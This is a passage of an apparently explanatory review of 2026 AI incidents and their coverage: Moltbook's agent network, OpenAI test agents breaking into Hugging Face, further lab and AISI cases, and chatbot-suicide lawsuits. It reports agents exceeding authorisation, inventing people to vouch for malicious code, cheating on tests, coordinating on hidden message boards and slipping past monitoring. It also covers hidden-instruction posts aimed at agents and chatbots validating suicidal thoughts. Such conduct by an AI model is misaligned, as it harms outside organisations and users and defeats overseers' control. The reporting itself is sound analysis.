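| Cryptocurrency promotion | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Probably started by a person |
| Hostility to humans | In between | 7.2-fold | Probably started by a person |
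| Talk of "my human" | Not classifiable | 3.9-fold | Suggested by the platform |
| Secret language | Not classifiable | 1.6-fold | Mixed |

The platform's instruction file included a suggestion that agents share something they had helped their human with, which explains the fifth theme. Li concluded that no viral theme came from a clearly autonomous agent.

### Why the test proves less than it seems to

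That conclusion is accurate but weak. Li could classify the first account for only four of the six themes, and so few of all the accounts Li classified were autonomous that four picked at random would include no autonomous account about half the time.

The search for origins was also crude because it relied on keywords, such as "existence" for the consciousness theme and "humans are" for hostility. Li treats a post about error correction in quantum computing, neuroscience and AI as the start of the consciousness story because it was the first to contain one of that theme's keywords. Nothing in the paper connects the post to the screenshots that people shared.

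Irregular timing has many causes besides human involvement. An agent may find nothing worth answering for two days, or its owner's laptop may be asleep. Regular timing also doesn't rule out human involvement. Four accounts wrote about a third of all the comments Li had collected by February 5, nearly all of them on that day. When several of these accounts commented on the same post, the typical gap between their comments was 12 seconds. Li attributes this to a coordinated bot farm, which posted automatically but which somebody had presumably built to flood the site.

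The shutdown may also have skewed Li's results. Li removed gaps shorter than one second but does not mention removing the long gap that the shutdown left in the record of every agent that posted both before and after it. An agent that posted exactly every four hours, with ten gaps before the shutdown, ten after it and one of 48 hours in between, would have a coefficient of about 1.5, so Li's rule would class it as human-influenced. Some of the 54.8 percent may have been misclassified in this way.

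Li nevertheless relies on the shutdown as the main check on the method. Moltbook had reset every agent's login, so owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Li reports that human-influenced agents returned first. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours, 87.7 percent had irregular timing, against 36.9 percent overall. But Li also reports that the autonomous share jumped to 47.9 percent after the restart, and attributes this to scheduled agents resuming before their owners re-engaged. These two accounts contradict each other about which agents returned first, and if either order counts as confirmation, the shutdown is a weak test of the method.

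The dates don't agree either. Li says the outage lasted 44 hours, but the methods section has it starting on the afternoon of January 31, which would make it about 68. It would have to have started on February 1 to last 44 hours. That date fits Wiz's log, which records that its researchers found they could still edit posts half an hour after midnight UTC that day.

Two other signals failed to support the timing measure. Promotional language, phrases that suggest a completed task and forced talk about being an AI were about as common among accounts with regular timing as among those with irregular timing. The kind of Twitter account that owned an agent made no difference either. Li takes this to mean that each signal captures a separate kind of human influence, but the same results would be expected if timing did not measure human influence at all. Deciding between these readings would require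 a set of posts whose true origin was known, which Li did not have. The paper was completed in less than three weeks, and Li warns that errors may remain.

### Whose post is it?

A better statistic might not help much. Zerhoudi, Granitzer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Behind the Prompt* that for any post an agent writes by itself, its owner could have produced the same post with a private instruction. If so, nothing visible from outside, including text, timing and votes, can settle who was behind a post. They allow a partial exception for an agent that responds to a news event faster than a person could write and send an instruction, since it probably acted alone. A slow response doesn't show either way. The problem would be smaller if platforms published the instructions that owners give their agents.

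The question of who was behind a post may not have a single answer, because an owner's instructions can range from "be helpful" to an exact text to post in a named community at 3 p.m. For *Looking for Something Weird to Happen*, Lai, Woemmel and colleagues (2026) interviewed 11 owners and surveyed 53 about how they steered their agents. One owner had supplied his agent with theology, slug biology and an invented pseudo-religion, and was then surprised by themes he had "never explicitly told it" about. Of the 53 surveyed, 38 had given their agent a persona or material of their own. These 53 aren't typical, since they all ran agents whose posts stood out from the rest. Moltbook also keeps no record of whether an owner drafted a post.

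The correction to the Moltbook story sometimes went too far. Schneier on Security's *On Moltbook* (2026) quotes the claim that "nothing happens without explicit human direction". An agent that wakes on a timer at night and replies to a stranger is under human direction only in the sense that its owner configured it and left it running. The blogger Scott Alexander asked his own agent to take part, and it wrote comments much like the others. In Astral Codex Ten's *Best Of Moltbook*, he points out that there were too many comments, arriving too quickly, for people to have written them all, but any particularly interesting post might have started with a person. That seems right. Readers had picked the handful of viral posts out of a vast number, and anyone with an app to sell had good reason to fake that kind of post.

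RMIT's *The Repost #09* (2026) reports disinformation researcher Esteban Ponce de León's view that the uncertainty also gives scammers a "deniability shield", because they can blame the agent for what they told it to write. Even when an agent really does attack someone in public, as one did after a volunteer programmer rejected its code, readers cannot tell from the post alone whether its owner asked for the attack.

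### What the spectacle hid

Most of what happened on Moltbook was dull. Li's keyword count found hostility to humans in 0.43 percent of posts before the shutdown and 0.06 percent afterward, but it included any post with the words "humans are", hostile or not. Holtz (2026), in *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph*, studied the first three and a half days and found that 93.5 percent of comments received no reply. So few replies make a conspiracy among the agents unlikely. About a third of all messages were exact copies of others, many of them advertisements for cryptocurrency. Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues (2026), in *Let There Be Claws*, found that the typical account made its first and last contributions about two and a half minutes apart. They declined to say who had written what. Lai and colleagues followed the steadier agents until June and found that, on average, each agent's posts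 became more repetitive over the weeks.

The security failures were real and put the agents' owners at risk. Schlicht, the site's founder, had said publicly that he "didn't write a single line of code" for the site and had left the coding to AI. The open database exposed 35,000 email addresses and thousands of private conversations between agents, some of which contained working credentials for other services. Wiz mentions no theft of these, so the flaw was a hazard but not a proven harm. Kahn cites an analysis that found hidden instructions in 2.6 percent of posts, written to make any agent that read them do something its owner hadn't asked for. Since these agents could act on their owners' computers, an agent that followed the instructions could have given away passwords or files. *When Agents Talk* (2026) attributes spam and hidden-instruction campaigns on the site to people who had bypassed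 its checks for whether a user was an agent.

Karpathy later came to a similar view. In a follow-up that Hacker News users relayed, he called the site a "dumpster fire", said that many posts were fake or explicitly prompted, and advised people not to run such agents on their own computers. Later articles and papers about Moltbook still tend to quote his first post.

Moltbook closed the holes in its database about three hours after Wiz first contacted it, and later reset the agents' logins. It was responding to the researchers' private warning, not to the manifestos. No regulator appears to have changed a rule because of the site. In March 2026, Facebook's owner, Meta, bought Moltbook (Sobhan, 2026, *Meta to acquire Moltbook, social media site for AI agents*), and the founders joined Meta's AI research unit. According to The Next Web's *Meta has bought Moltbook, the AI agent ‘social network’*,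 the site's known problems did not deter Meta, which praised Moltbook's "always-on directory" for connecting agents in its statement.

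## OpenAI's models and Hugging Face: a real event and its retelling

Nobody could establish who was behind the manifestos on Moltbook, but OpenAI had logs of a far more serious incident involving its AI agents in July 2026. Models it was testing with reduced safeguards got out of their test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for others to download. No person had directed them to attack it. Headlines reported these facts correctly. Over the next ten weeks, companies, testers and journalists disclosed more cases. Their figures ranged from six to tens of thousands and measured quite different things.

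### From July 16 to August 26

Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on July 16, a few days after the intrusion. The company had found that an "autonomous AI agent system" had carried out the whole attack and reached some internal datasets and several credentials. It did not know which model was behind the agents. It suggested either a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without restrictions, but neither guess was right. Hugging Face found no tampering with the models and datasets its users download, and it reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

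Four days later, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) described the breach as apparently one of the first documented cases of an AI agent driving a cyberattack. OpenAI did not announce until July 21 that the agents were its own, so readers of the article would have pictured criminals with a powerful new tool.

In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) said it had been testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, with some of the usual safeguards off to find the limits of their abilities. The models had entered Hugging Face's systems to look for the test's answers. OpenAI called the incident "unprecedented" and described the models as "hyperfocused" on a narrow goal.

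The same post included a chart of how far AI hacking skills had advanced and an invitation to apply for access to OpenAI's models. The security expert Marcus Hutchins, quoted in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, called it "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". That is a fair criticism of the post's tone, but publicity doesn't explain the event itself, because Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in five days earlier without knowing who was responsible.

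OpenAI released details slowly. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions on July 23. Two days later Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI for "radical transparency" and $100 million worth of computing power to build cyber defenses, according to IT Pro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. On July 28 OpenAI corrected its announcement, saying the "pre-release" model was a research prototype it had never meant to release, and added that the agents had also used four accounts on four other services.

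OpenAI published a fuller account on August 26 in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and a longer technical report. The same day, METR and Redwood Research, two research groups that study dangerous behavior in AI systems, published their own investigation, which was limited in scope and time. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI had asked the investigators to look only at July 7 to 13, and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) records that three people worked at OpenAI's offices over a total of six days.

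### What the first accounts left out

Until August, people had thought that one or two agents were involved in the incident. METR found that about 700 had attacked Hugging Face over six days, and that about 1,200 had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). The agents were separate runs of a few AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) explains that each run had its own isolated environment.

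OpenAI's first post also made the company look more vigilant than it was. In it, OpenAI credited its security team with discovering the activity "internally". The August timeline dates the alert to July 19, three days after Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the breach and about a week after the agents had entered Hugging Face's systems. In late May, one OpenAI team had noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet, but the staff handling a related outage in early July did not understand what that meant. OpenAI already had software that checks models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct. OpenAI calculates that the software would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach if it had been running on these tests.

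The agents behaved differently from one another. One wrote that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" and carried on. Another stopped for that reason, then resumed when a different agent posted "GO" on the message board. Others left the group, including one that called what it saw there "clearly unethical" and wrote, "We won't." Most of the agents already had the answer they needed, but they kept going because they wrongly assumed that OpenAI's scoring software would require more. The intrusion therefore did not improve any score.

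Two conditions of the test mattered a great deal. It included 198 tasks, out of 898, that no OpenAI model had solved, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The agents also ran without the instructions and controls that surround a model in ChatGPT. In a similar test later, OpenAI found that restoring these could reduce the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. The incident therefore doesn't show how often models would do this in ordinary use, but anyone whose systems a test can reach still has reason for concern.

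### The search for other cases

Anthropic began looking through its own records two days after OpenAI's admission. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, describes Anthropic's review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In six of them, Claude had gained unauthorized access to three organizations' real systems. The prompt had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but Anthropic and an outside testing company, Irregular, had misunderstood each other and left the connection open. In the worst case, Claude got into a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data. Two of the organizations had noticed nothing until Anthropic contacted them, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third.

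Fortune (2026) presented this as the second time in a month that a major AI lab had disclosed "real-world autonomous hacks". The phrase is accurate, but it leaves out the most important difference between the two cases. OpenAI's models had overcome the barriers around them, while Claude had used outside access that its testers had told it did not exist. An NPR story, Michigan Public's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?*, makes this distinction and adds that the two cases were not equally serious.

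On August 4 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed a third kind of case. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes giving seven models a difficult hacking task and deliberately allowing them internet access. In 10 of 122 runs, AISI found 19 actions against real people and organizations that went beyond the task. In the most serious, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to vouch for it. A human maintainer refused the code. AISI found no resulting harm, and no agent escaped its test environment. The attempt was a near miss, unlike the Hugging Face incident, in which the company lost control of real credentials and private data.

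The same day, OpenAI disclosed that its models, too, had broken into a real website during a test at Irregular. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* explains that the site had the same name as a fictional company in the test, much as in one of Anthropic's cases.

Reuters, not OpenAI, disclosed the next incident, reporting on September 4 that the company's agents had taken over a nearly abandoned German programming wiki. *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* (Stanciuc, 2026) puts the number of edits at more than 15,000, all made in May and June and undetected until late August. The agents had used the site to share tips for cheating on tests. According to *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board* (Nolan, 2026), unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives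 had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI confirmed the incident, denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone, and pointed out that the industry has no standard for disclosing such events. It did not say when it had learned of the incident.

On September 16 the company disclosed six more cases and a new reporting process (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). Outsiders kept finding others, again including the owner of an affected site. *OpenAI-Agenten in Wikipedia* (Januschewsky, 2026) relays an October 5 report from the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia. Agents that the foundation attributes to OpenAI had edited its wikis, attacked a note-taking tool and loaded its servers with millions of requests.

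### Runs, actions, edits and "incidents"

The largest figure, tens of thousands of incidents, came from *Scoop* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report of September 26. Unnamed sources told Mills that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining these incidents, in which models had taken steps that an outside evaluator would consider problematic. The total covers both real use and tests, including tests in which companies had tried to provoke misbehavior, and it counts failed attempts as well as successful ones. Mills wrote that most of the incidents were not known to have caused real-world harm.

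| Reported by | Figure | What it counts | Out of how many |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Examiner | about 700 | Agents that attacked Hugging Face, all in one incident | About 1,200 on the message board |
| Anthropic | 6 | Test runs in which Claude entered real organizations' systems | 141,006 runs |
| AISI | 19 | Unsanctioned actions, including failed attempts, in 10 runs | 122 runs |
| Stanciuc | over 15,000 | Edits to a single wiki | Unknown |
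| Mills | tens of thousands | Problematic steps of many kinds, most not known to have caused harm | Unknown |

These figures can't be added together or ranked because they measure different things. Anthropic searched a large collection of tests for runs in which the model had actually got into somebody's systems, and its figures amount to one run in about 23,500. AISI counted attempts on one very hard task with open internet access, and its figures amount to one run in 12. The gap between these rates doesn't show that Claude is safer in Anthropic's tests. AISI also warns that its 19 actions were not separate incidents, since most came from a single sustained effort by one agent.

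A rate can also change because someone has looked in more places. By September Anthropic had scanned about 481 million transcripts and found one more case, from January, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. That made four incidents in 481 million transcripts, a rate more than two thousand times lower than three in 141,006. The second search presumably included a great many transcripts in which the model had little chance to attack anything, since Claude had not improved by that factor between July and September.

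The Axios figure is a composite report, a single news item or database entry that bundles many separate events or estimates. Mills explains how the number could get so large. Companies run hundreds of thousands of tests or more, and in one set of adversarial tests where the task could not be solved from inside the test environment, Claude Opus 5.5 tried to leave it in 1.5 percent of runs. At that rate, a million runs would produce 15,000 attempts, even if every one failed. The next day, Common Dreams put the number in the headline of *AI Giants Probe 'Tens of Thousands' of Security Incidents* (2026), next to "Some Involving Government Sites", and described it as fueling calls for government action. A reader of that headline could easily think there had been tens of thousands of incidents as serious as some recent ones, in which OpenAI's agents had breached an Australian government website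 and posted 53 images from ChatGPT users online.

Bundling can also make a count too low. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI harms, covers AISI's report and news coverage of security breaches by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents in a single entry, so anyone counting entries would count them all as one incident.

### The dispute over "rogue"

The press supplied the word "rogue", which appeared in neither OpenAI's July announcement nor Anthropic's. NPR used "went rogue" in a subheading. The Associated Press (AP) story of July 31, *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (Chan, 2026), referred to OpenAI's "rogue models". Euronews used the word in its headline on the wiki case, *Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki* (2026).

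Headlines about OpenAI's six cases of September 16 show how much wording affects how alarming the same events sound. *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* (Kobie, 2026) used the popular term "rogue". The Irish Times' *'You do not answer to corporations or governments'* (2026) led with the most alarming quotation available, although the rest of its headline was about AI systems that hid errors. The AP story, which ABC News ran as *OpenAI flags concerning new AI behavior* (2026), was much calmer.

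That same month the AP warned journalists against humanlike language. "Artificial intelligence systems do not think, feel, want, or understand," it wrote, and it advised reporters to explain what a system does, how well it works, who built it and whom it could affect. Anika Collier Navaroli takes up this advice in Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Can’t Really ‘Go Rogue’* (2026). She describes a young relative who got onto a hotel's Wi-Fi by remembering, from an earlier vacation, that the password was a surname and a room number. Nobody would write that the child had escaped containment. Her main objection is that words such as "rogue" move responsibility from the company to the machine. (Her own comparison explains a machine by means of a child, which suggests how hard the habit is to avoid.)

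Several security experts also blame people. In Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking*, Aviv Nahum of Above Security attributes the incidents to "preventable security mistakes" rather than "autonomous rebellion". Ram Varadarajan of Acalvio argues that when safety testing relies entirely on the test environment, the environment is the weak point. Anthropic at first took a similar view of its three cases, judging them closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (the effort to make models act as people intend).

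Others think this misses the important fact that the models kept pursuing a goal beyond what anyone had asked for. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* complains that few people seemed ready to acknowledge what the attack implied. (Its author discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic.) AISI stresses that nobody had told its agents to deceive, and that the deception was a by-product of pursuing the task.

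Differences in how the models behaved count against blaming a bad test environment alone. Of the seven models AISI tested, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35, while the other five took none in the remaining 44. Among Anthropic's three models, Opus 4.7 continued its attack after recognizing that the target was real, Mythos 5 reasoned its way back to believing it was in a simulation, and the newest stopped. These comparisons are rough, because Anthropic's cases were three separate accidents, not an experiment, and a weaker model may behave well only because it isn't capable of misbehaving.

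By the end of August Anthropic had moved closer to that view. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) names two alignment problems alongside the security failure. The models had interpreted evidence in ways that suited the task, and they had been willing to do harm to finish it. Anthropic also reports an experiment on where such conduct might come from, in which it trained a model on 80 environments where cheating could earn a high score. In simulations, that model broke out of its test environment and attacked outside systems. The version from before this training and Anthropic's public models did not misbehave to the same degree.

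That experiment weakens both sides' arguments a little. The conduct can be a real property of the model and also the result of careless training, for which people are responsible. The fixes differ, however. Better barriers would have protected Hugging Face in July, but they would not have changed a model's inclination to look for a way around them.

"Rogue" suggests that a system has abandoned its task for aims of its own. Anthropic saw no sign of that in its cases. OpenAI's cases are less clear, since some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting access for the group, but their behavior still grew out of trying to pass a test. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, prefers "genie behavior", presumably after the genie that grants wishes literally, though his headline still uses "rogue". AISI's term, "unsanctioned", is less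 dramatic but better, because it means the agents went beyond what anyone had allowed, without implying why.

### A warning of what?

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot", which in AI safety means an event that does limited damage but shows, while there is still time to act, that something much worse is possible. Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators, also used the term, and adds in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that this might be the last warning shot people get.

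People who saw this as a warning disagreed about what it warned of. OpenAI and Cotra worried about developers losing control of their own models. Alex Stamos, a security executive, told NPR he was glad the attacks had happened because they showed what hacking would look like in six months, when criminals and governments would have models this capable. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI’s reports on its AI agents’ attack on Hugging Face*, thought the reports should make every company rethink how it secures AI agents. A developer that heeded only Stamos's warning would strengthen its defenses against outsiders and might never check what its own tests were doing.

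Nobody yet knew how common such events were. In early guidance to clients, *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents*, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler wrote that two disclosures in nine days showed the risk was "no longer hypothetical" but did not establish an industry pattern.

There had been earlier warnings. For a report covering February and March 2026, METR had collected cases in which agents knowingly acted against their users' intentions. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, which it has updated since, lists 44 cases, 25 of which involved both exceeding limits and deception. Few people outside the field had paid attention to them. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes how METR took the opportunity after the attack to ask companies to log such events systematically and to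 let independent researchers investigate the worst.

### What followed, and what the event caused

In the weeks after the incident, OpenAI locked away the prototype, paused part of the training of models it meant to release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold. It also isolated its tests more tightly and set stricter alignment requirements from training through to release. Software must now monitor the written reasoning of OpenAI's most capable models whenever they use tools in training or tests. If the most severe kind of alert goes off, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

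The incident clearly caused some of this, such as locking away the prototype. OpenAI cites the incident and the capabilities of its upcoming model Astra as separate reasons for the rest, so outsiders can't tell how much of it the company would have done anyway. The cause of the training pause OpenAI announced in late September is even harder to identify, because the pause also followed the wiki report, the leaked images and the government websites.

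The best evidence of an effect comes from a post by Anthropic, which states that OpenAI's disclosure prompted its review. Anthropic stopped its cyber tests on the day it found the first suspicious transcripts. Before resuming them, it built software that blocks attempts to leave a test environment, and it asked outside testers to confirm that every task can be solved and to phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as facts that might be false. The post also covers earlier measures. In February, Anthropic discarded three days of training after seeing a model game its rewards. In April, it froze changes to its training environments for about a month and began a security drive that involved roughly 150 product engineers. Anthropic gives these dates, but because the post is about its response to the summer's incidents, a reader skimming it could easily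 credit the incidents with all of these measures.

AISI introduced its new controls in response to an alarm in its own systems. Its agents misbehaved between July 25 and 28, when OpenAI's admission had been front-page news for days. AISI was still running hacking tests with an open internet connection and no live monitoring, and it concedes that it was too slow to revisit that decision. The dramatic story alone had not led a specialist tester to change its settings within a week.

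The political response consisted mostly of demands. Mills says the Hugging Face incident and those that followed led top AI executives to call for a slowdown. Two members of Congress, Pat Ryan and Greg Casar, asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases, and Ryan said it refused to answer. OpenAI later asked Congress to require prompt notice when a model gets around security controls. According to one watchdog group, existing American transparency laws did not require this.

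### Where the attention went

On the whole, the drama directed attention well. It prompted a search that found intrusions the victims hadn't noticed, and it made OpenAI's silence about the wiki newsworthy. Without the Hugging Face incident, people might have dismissed 15,000 edits to a dormant website as spam. Unlike the Air Force drone story, this one proved true when checked, and later evidence added to it.

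Someone who read only the first headline, on July 20, would have learned that an AI agent had broken into a company, but not who was running it. A reader who stopped at OpenAI's admission the next day would have thought that one or two models had escaped and that OpenAI had caught them itself. Neither would have known about the signs in May or the monitoring that nobody had switched on.

Both would probably also have missed a problem that Hugging Face described in its first disclosure. When its staff asked leading commercial models to analyze the attack, the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained attack code. The staff instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, on their own machines. OpenAI has since given Hugging Face special access to its models, but a smaller company under attack may not have such access.

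The image of an AI breaking out also drew attention away from the companies that build the tests. Irregular built the evaluations in all four of Anthropic's cases, and one of OpenAI's break-ins happened there too. The Next Web concluded that the problem was the supply chain for evaluations, which is much less dramatic than a swarm of agents and probably easier to fix.

Monitoring of models' written reasoning, one of the main safeguards OpenAI promised in August, deserved more notice than it got. Nolan reports that when OpenAI was rolling out Astra in early September, its own tests had found a substantial decline in how much the model's written reasoning reveals about possible misbehavior.

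## Chatbots and suicide: individual deaths, new duties and the missing rate

OpenAI's logs eventually showed what its agents had done to Hugging Face. Logs are also the main evidence in the lawsuits over chatbots and suicide, but they record private conversations that few people outside the cases have read in full. The deaths of Sewell Setzer, at 14, and Adam Raine, at 16, have probably done more than any others to shape the rules on chatbots.

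Suicide rarely has a single cause. The World Health Organization advises journalists not to suggest that it does, and not to describe methods. A wrongful-death lawsuit pulls the other way, because the family must argue that a product was a cause of the death. (In the United States, anyone in crisis can call or text 988 at any hour.)

### Sewell Setzer

Setzer, who lived in Florida, died in February 2024. For several months he had been talking to a chatbot based on *Game of Thrones* on Character.AI, an app where users talk to invented personas. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued that October. Dawn reports that she alleged he had become emotionally dependent on the chatbot, and Fortune (2026) describes some of the conversations as sexualized. He had also been struggling with his mental health, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026).

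The defendants argued that the First Amendment protected what the chatbot wrote. In May 2025 the judge rejected that defense at an early stage of the case and let most of Garcia's claims proceed. The ruling did not establish that the chatbot had contributed to Setzer's death.

Garcia settled with Character.AI, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google in January 2026, so no jury considered the question. Duffy reports for CNN that the defendants also settled four other families' cases in New York, Colorado and Texas. The court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalize the agreement or show good cause to reopen the case. The parties did not disclose the terms, and Fortune found no admission of liability in the filings. A settlement is weak evidence about what happened, because a company may pay to avoid the cost and publicity of a trial even when it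 expects to win.

### Adam Raine

Raine, a high school student in California, died in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on August 26. According to *Raine v. OpenAI, Complaint* (2025), he began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and, over thousands of chats, came to treat it as his closest confidant. The complaint alleges that ChatGPT validated his darkest thoughts, gave him information about methods of suicide and drew him away from his family. It blames the design of GPT-4o, the model he used, particularly its memory of intimate details, its show of human empathy and its tendency to agree with users.

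OpenAI answered in November, calling the death a tragedy but denying that ChatGPT had caused it. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) quotes the company's claim that Raine had told the chatbot he had suicidal thoughts for several years before he first used it. TechSpot reports that OpenAI also attributed the harm to his "misuse" of ChatGPT, citing terms that forbid users to seek advice about self-harm. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called OpenAI's response "disturbing".

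Each side cites a count from the same chat history. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI's monitoring flagged more than 200 mentions of suicide from Raine, and ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times. OpenAI says that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times. All of these figures could be correct. The complaint acknowledges that ChatGPT sometimes added crisis resources but calls them "perfunctory", so the two sides mainly disagree about what came before and after those resources in the chats. OpenAI says the complaint quotes the chats selectively. PC Gamer notes that the company gave the court the full transcripts under seal, so the public can't check either account.

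OpenAI conceded in a blog post on the day the Raines sued that its safeguards can become less reliable as a conversation grows long. It did not say that this had happened in Raine's case.

The family later amended its complaint but kept the same seven legal claims (*Raine v. OpenAI, First Amended Complaint*). A California court has since grouped the case with others like it. *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) lists five wrongful-death claims among the eight cases that the plaintiffs' motion describes. Two concern teenagers, Raine and a 17-year-old, and three concern adults aged 23, 26 and 48. The litigation was still at an early stage in August 2026, when the judge approved the plaintiffs' lead lawyers (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026). In October, Tech Justice Law (2026),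 which helped bring the Raine case, announced further lawsuits, including one over the death of a 15-year-old.

### What changed after the lawsuits

Around the time Garcia sued, Character.AI announced a pop-up that directs users to a crisis line when they type certain phrases about self-harm. A year later it stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots. The company's explanation is unusually direct evidence that news stories changed a product. It cited questions raised in news reports and by regulators about how such conversations affect teenagers, even when content filters work perfectly.

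OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, a month after the Raines sued the company. Parents can link their account to their teenager's, set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable, and receive an alert if the system detects signs of acute distress. In October the company updated GPT-5, then its main model, to respond better to people in crisis.

California's companion-chatbot law, SB 243, has been in force since January 2026. It covers chatbots that give humanlike replies and can meet a user's social needs over many conversations, a definition broad enough to include ChatGPT as well as Character.AI. Companies must have a protocol to prevent their chatbots from producing content about suicide or self-harm, and must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. If a company knows that a user is a minor, it must tell them that the chatbot is an AI and, at least every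 three hours, remind them of this and suggest a break. People injured by a violation can sue. The law as signed also requires companies to report each year, starting in July 2027, how many crisis referrals they made.

The families' influence on this law is well documented. State senator Steve Padilla introduced it in January 2025, three months after Garcia sued and before Raine died. He cited Setzer's death in arguing for it, and Garcia testified in support. After the Raines sued, Padilla wrote to every member of the legislature about their son's case. When Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill in October, his announcement included a statement from Garcia.

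On the same day, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, which would have barred companies from offering companion chatbots to minors if the chatbots could foreseeably encourage self-harm or certain other dangers. He objected that the bill might amount to a ban on minors using such products. About two weeks later, Character.AI announced that it would ban minors from open-ended chat.

In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and Character.AI, to explain how they test and monitor companion chatbots' effects on children. The order gathers information and doesn't accuse the companies of breaking the law. Days later Garcia and Raine's father, Matthew, testified before a Senate subcommittee. In October its chairman, Josh Hawley, and Senator Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would ban AI companions for minors.

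Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed on October 14. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims of safety, especially to parents. The states also object to ChatGPT's medical and tax advice, OpenAI's collection of children's data, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face. Many of the claims resemble those that state attorneys general had recently settled with Meta over social media, so the deaths are only part of the reason for these suits.

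### How often chatbots reply badly

None of these cases shows how often a chatbot responds badly to someone who is thinking about suicide. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) tried to estimate this for the United States in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*. They define exposure as the number of conversations in which users seek support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and count each one as a harm if the chatbot encourages those thoughts or fails to discourage them.

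In October 2025, OpenAI reported that about 0.15 percent of its users in a given week have conversations with "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent". ChatGPT had about 850 million weekly users that December, so that share would be nearly 1.3 million people a week worldwide.

Mengesha and colleagues first estimated how many Americans used any chatbot. For January 2024 they took ChatGPT's 140 million weekly users and assumed that 18 percent were in the United States. ChatGPT then received about 75 percent of web traffic to the main AI services, so they scaled the result up to cover the others:

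140 million × 0.18 ÷ 0.75 ≈ 34 million people a week

For December 2025, the same method gives 243 million. They then assumed that 0.15 percent of these people had a relevant conversation each week, which gives about 51,000 conversations a week in January 2024 and 365,000 in December 2025. The yearly totals are about 4 million for 2024 and 12 million for 2025.

Mengesha and colleagues then estimated the share of undesired replies from test results that OpenAI had published for GPT-4o and two versions of GPT-5, partly as charts and relative changes. They inferred a share of about 60 percent until July 2025, 20 percent in August and September, and 8 percent from October. Applying those shares month by month gave 2.4 million conversations with an undesired reply in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. The harm rate therefore fell from 60 percent in 2024 to about 33 percent in 2025, while total harm grew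 by two-thirds.

### The assumptions behind the falling rate

The fall in the harm rate doesn't depend on the 0.15 percent figure, which changes the number of conversations and the number of bad replies by the same proportion and so cancels out when one is divided by the other. If the true figure were 0.3 percent, both totals would double and the harm rate would still fall from 60 percent to about 33 percent. The figure does affect the growth in exposure, because Mengesha and colleagues took it from a single report from October 2025 and applied it to every week of both years. If people became more willing to confide in chatbots over that time, the number of conversations more than tripled.

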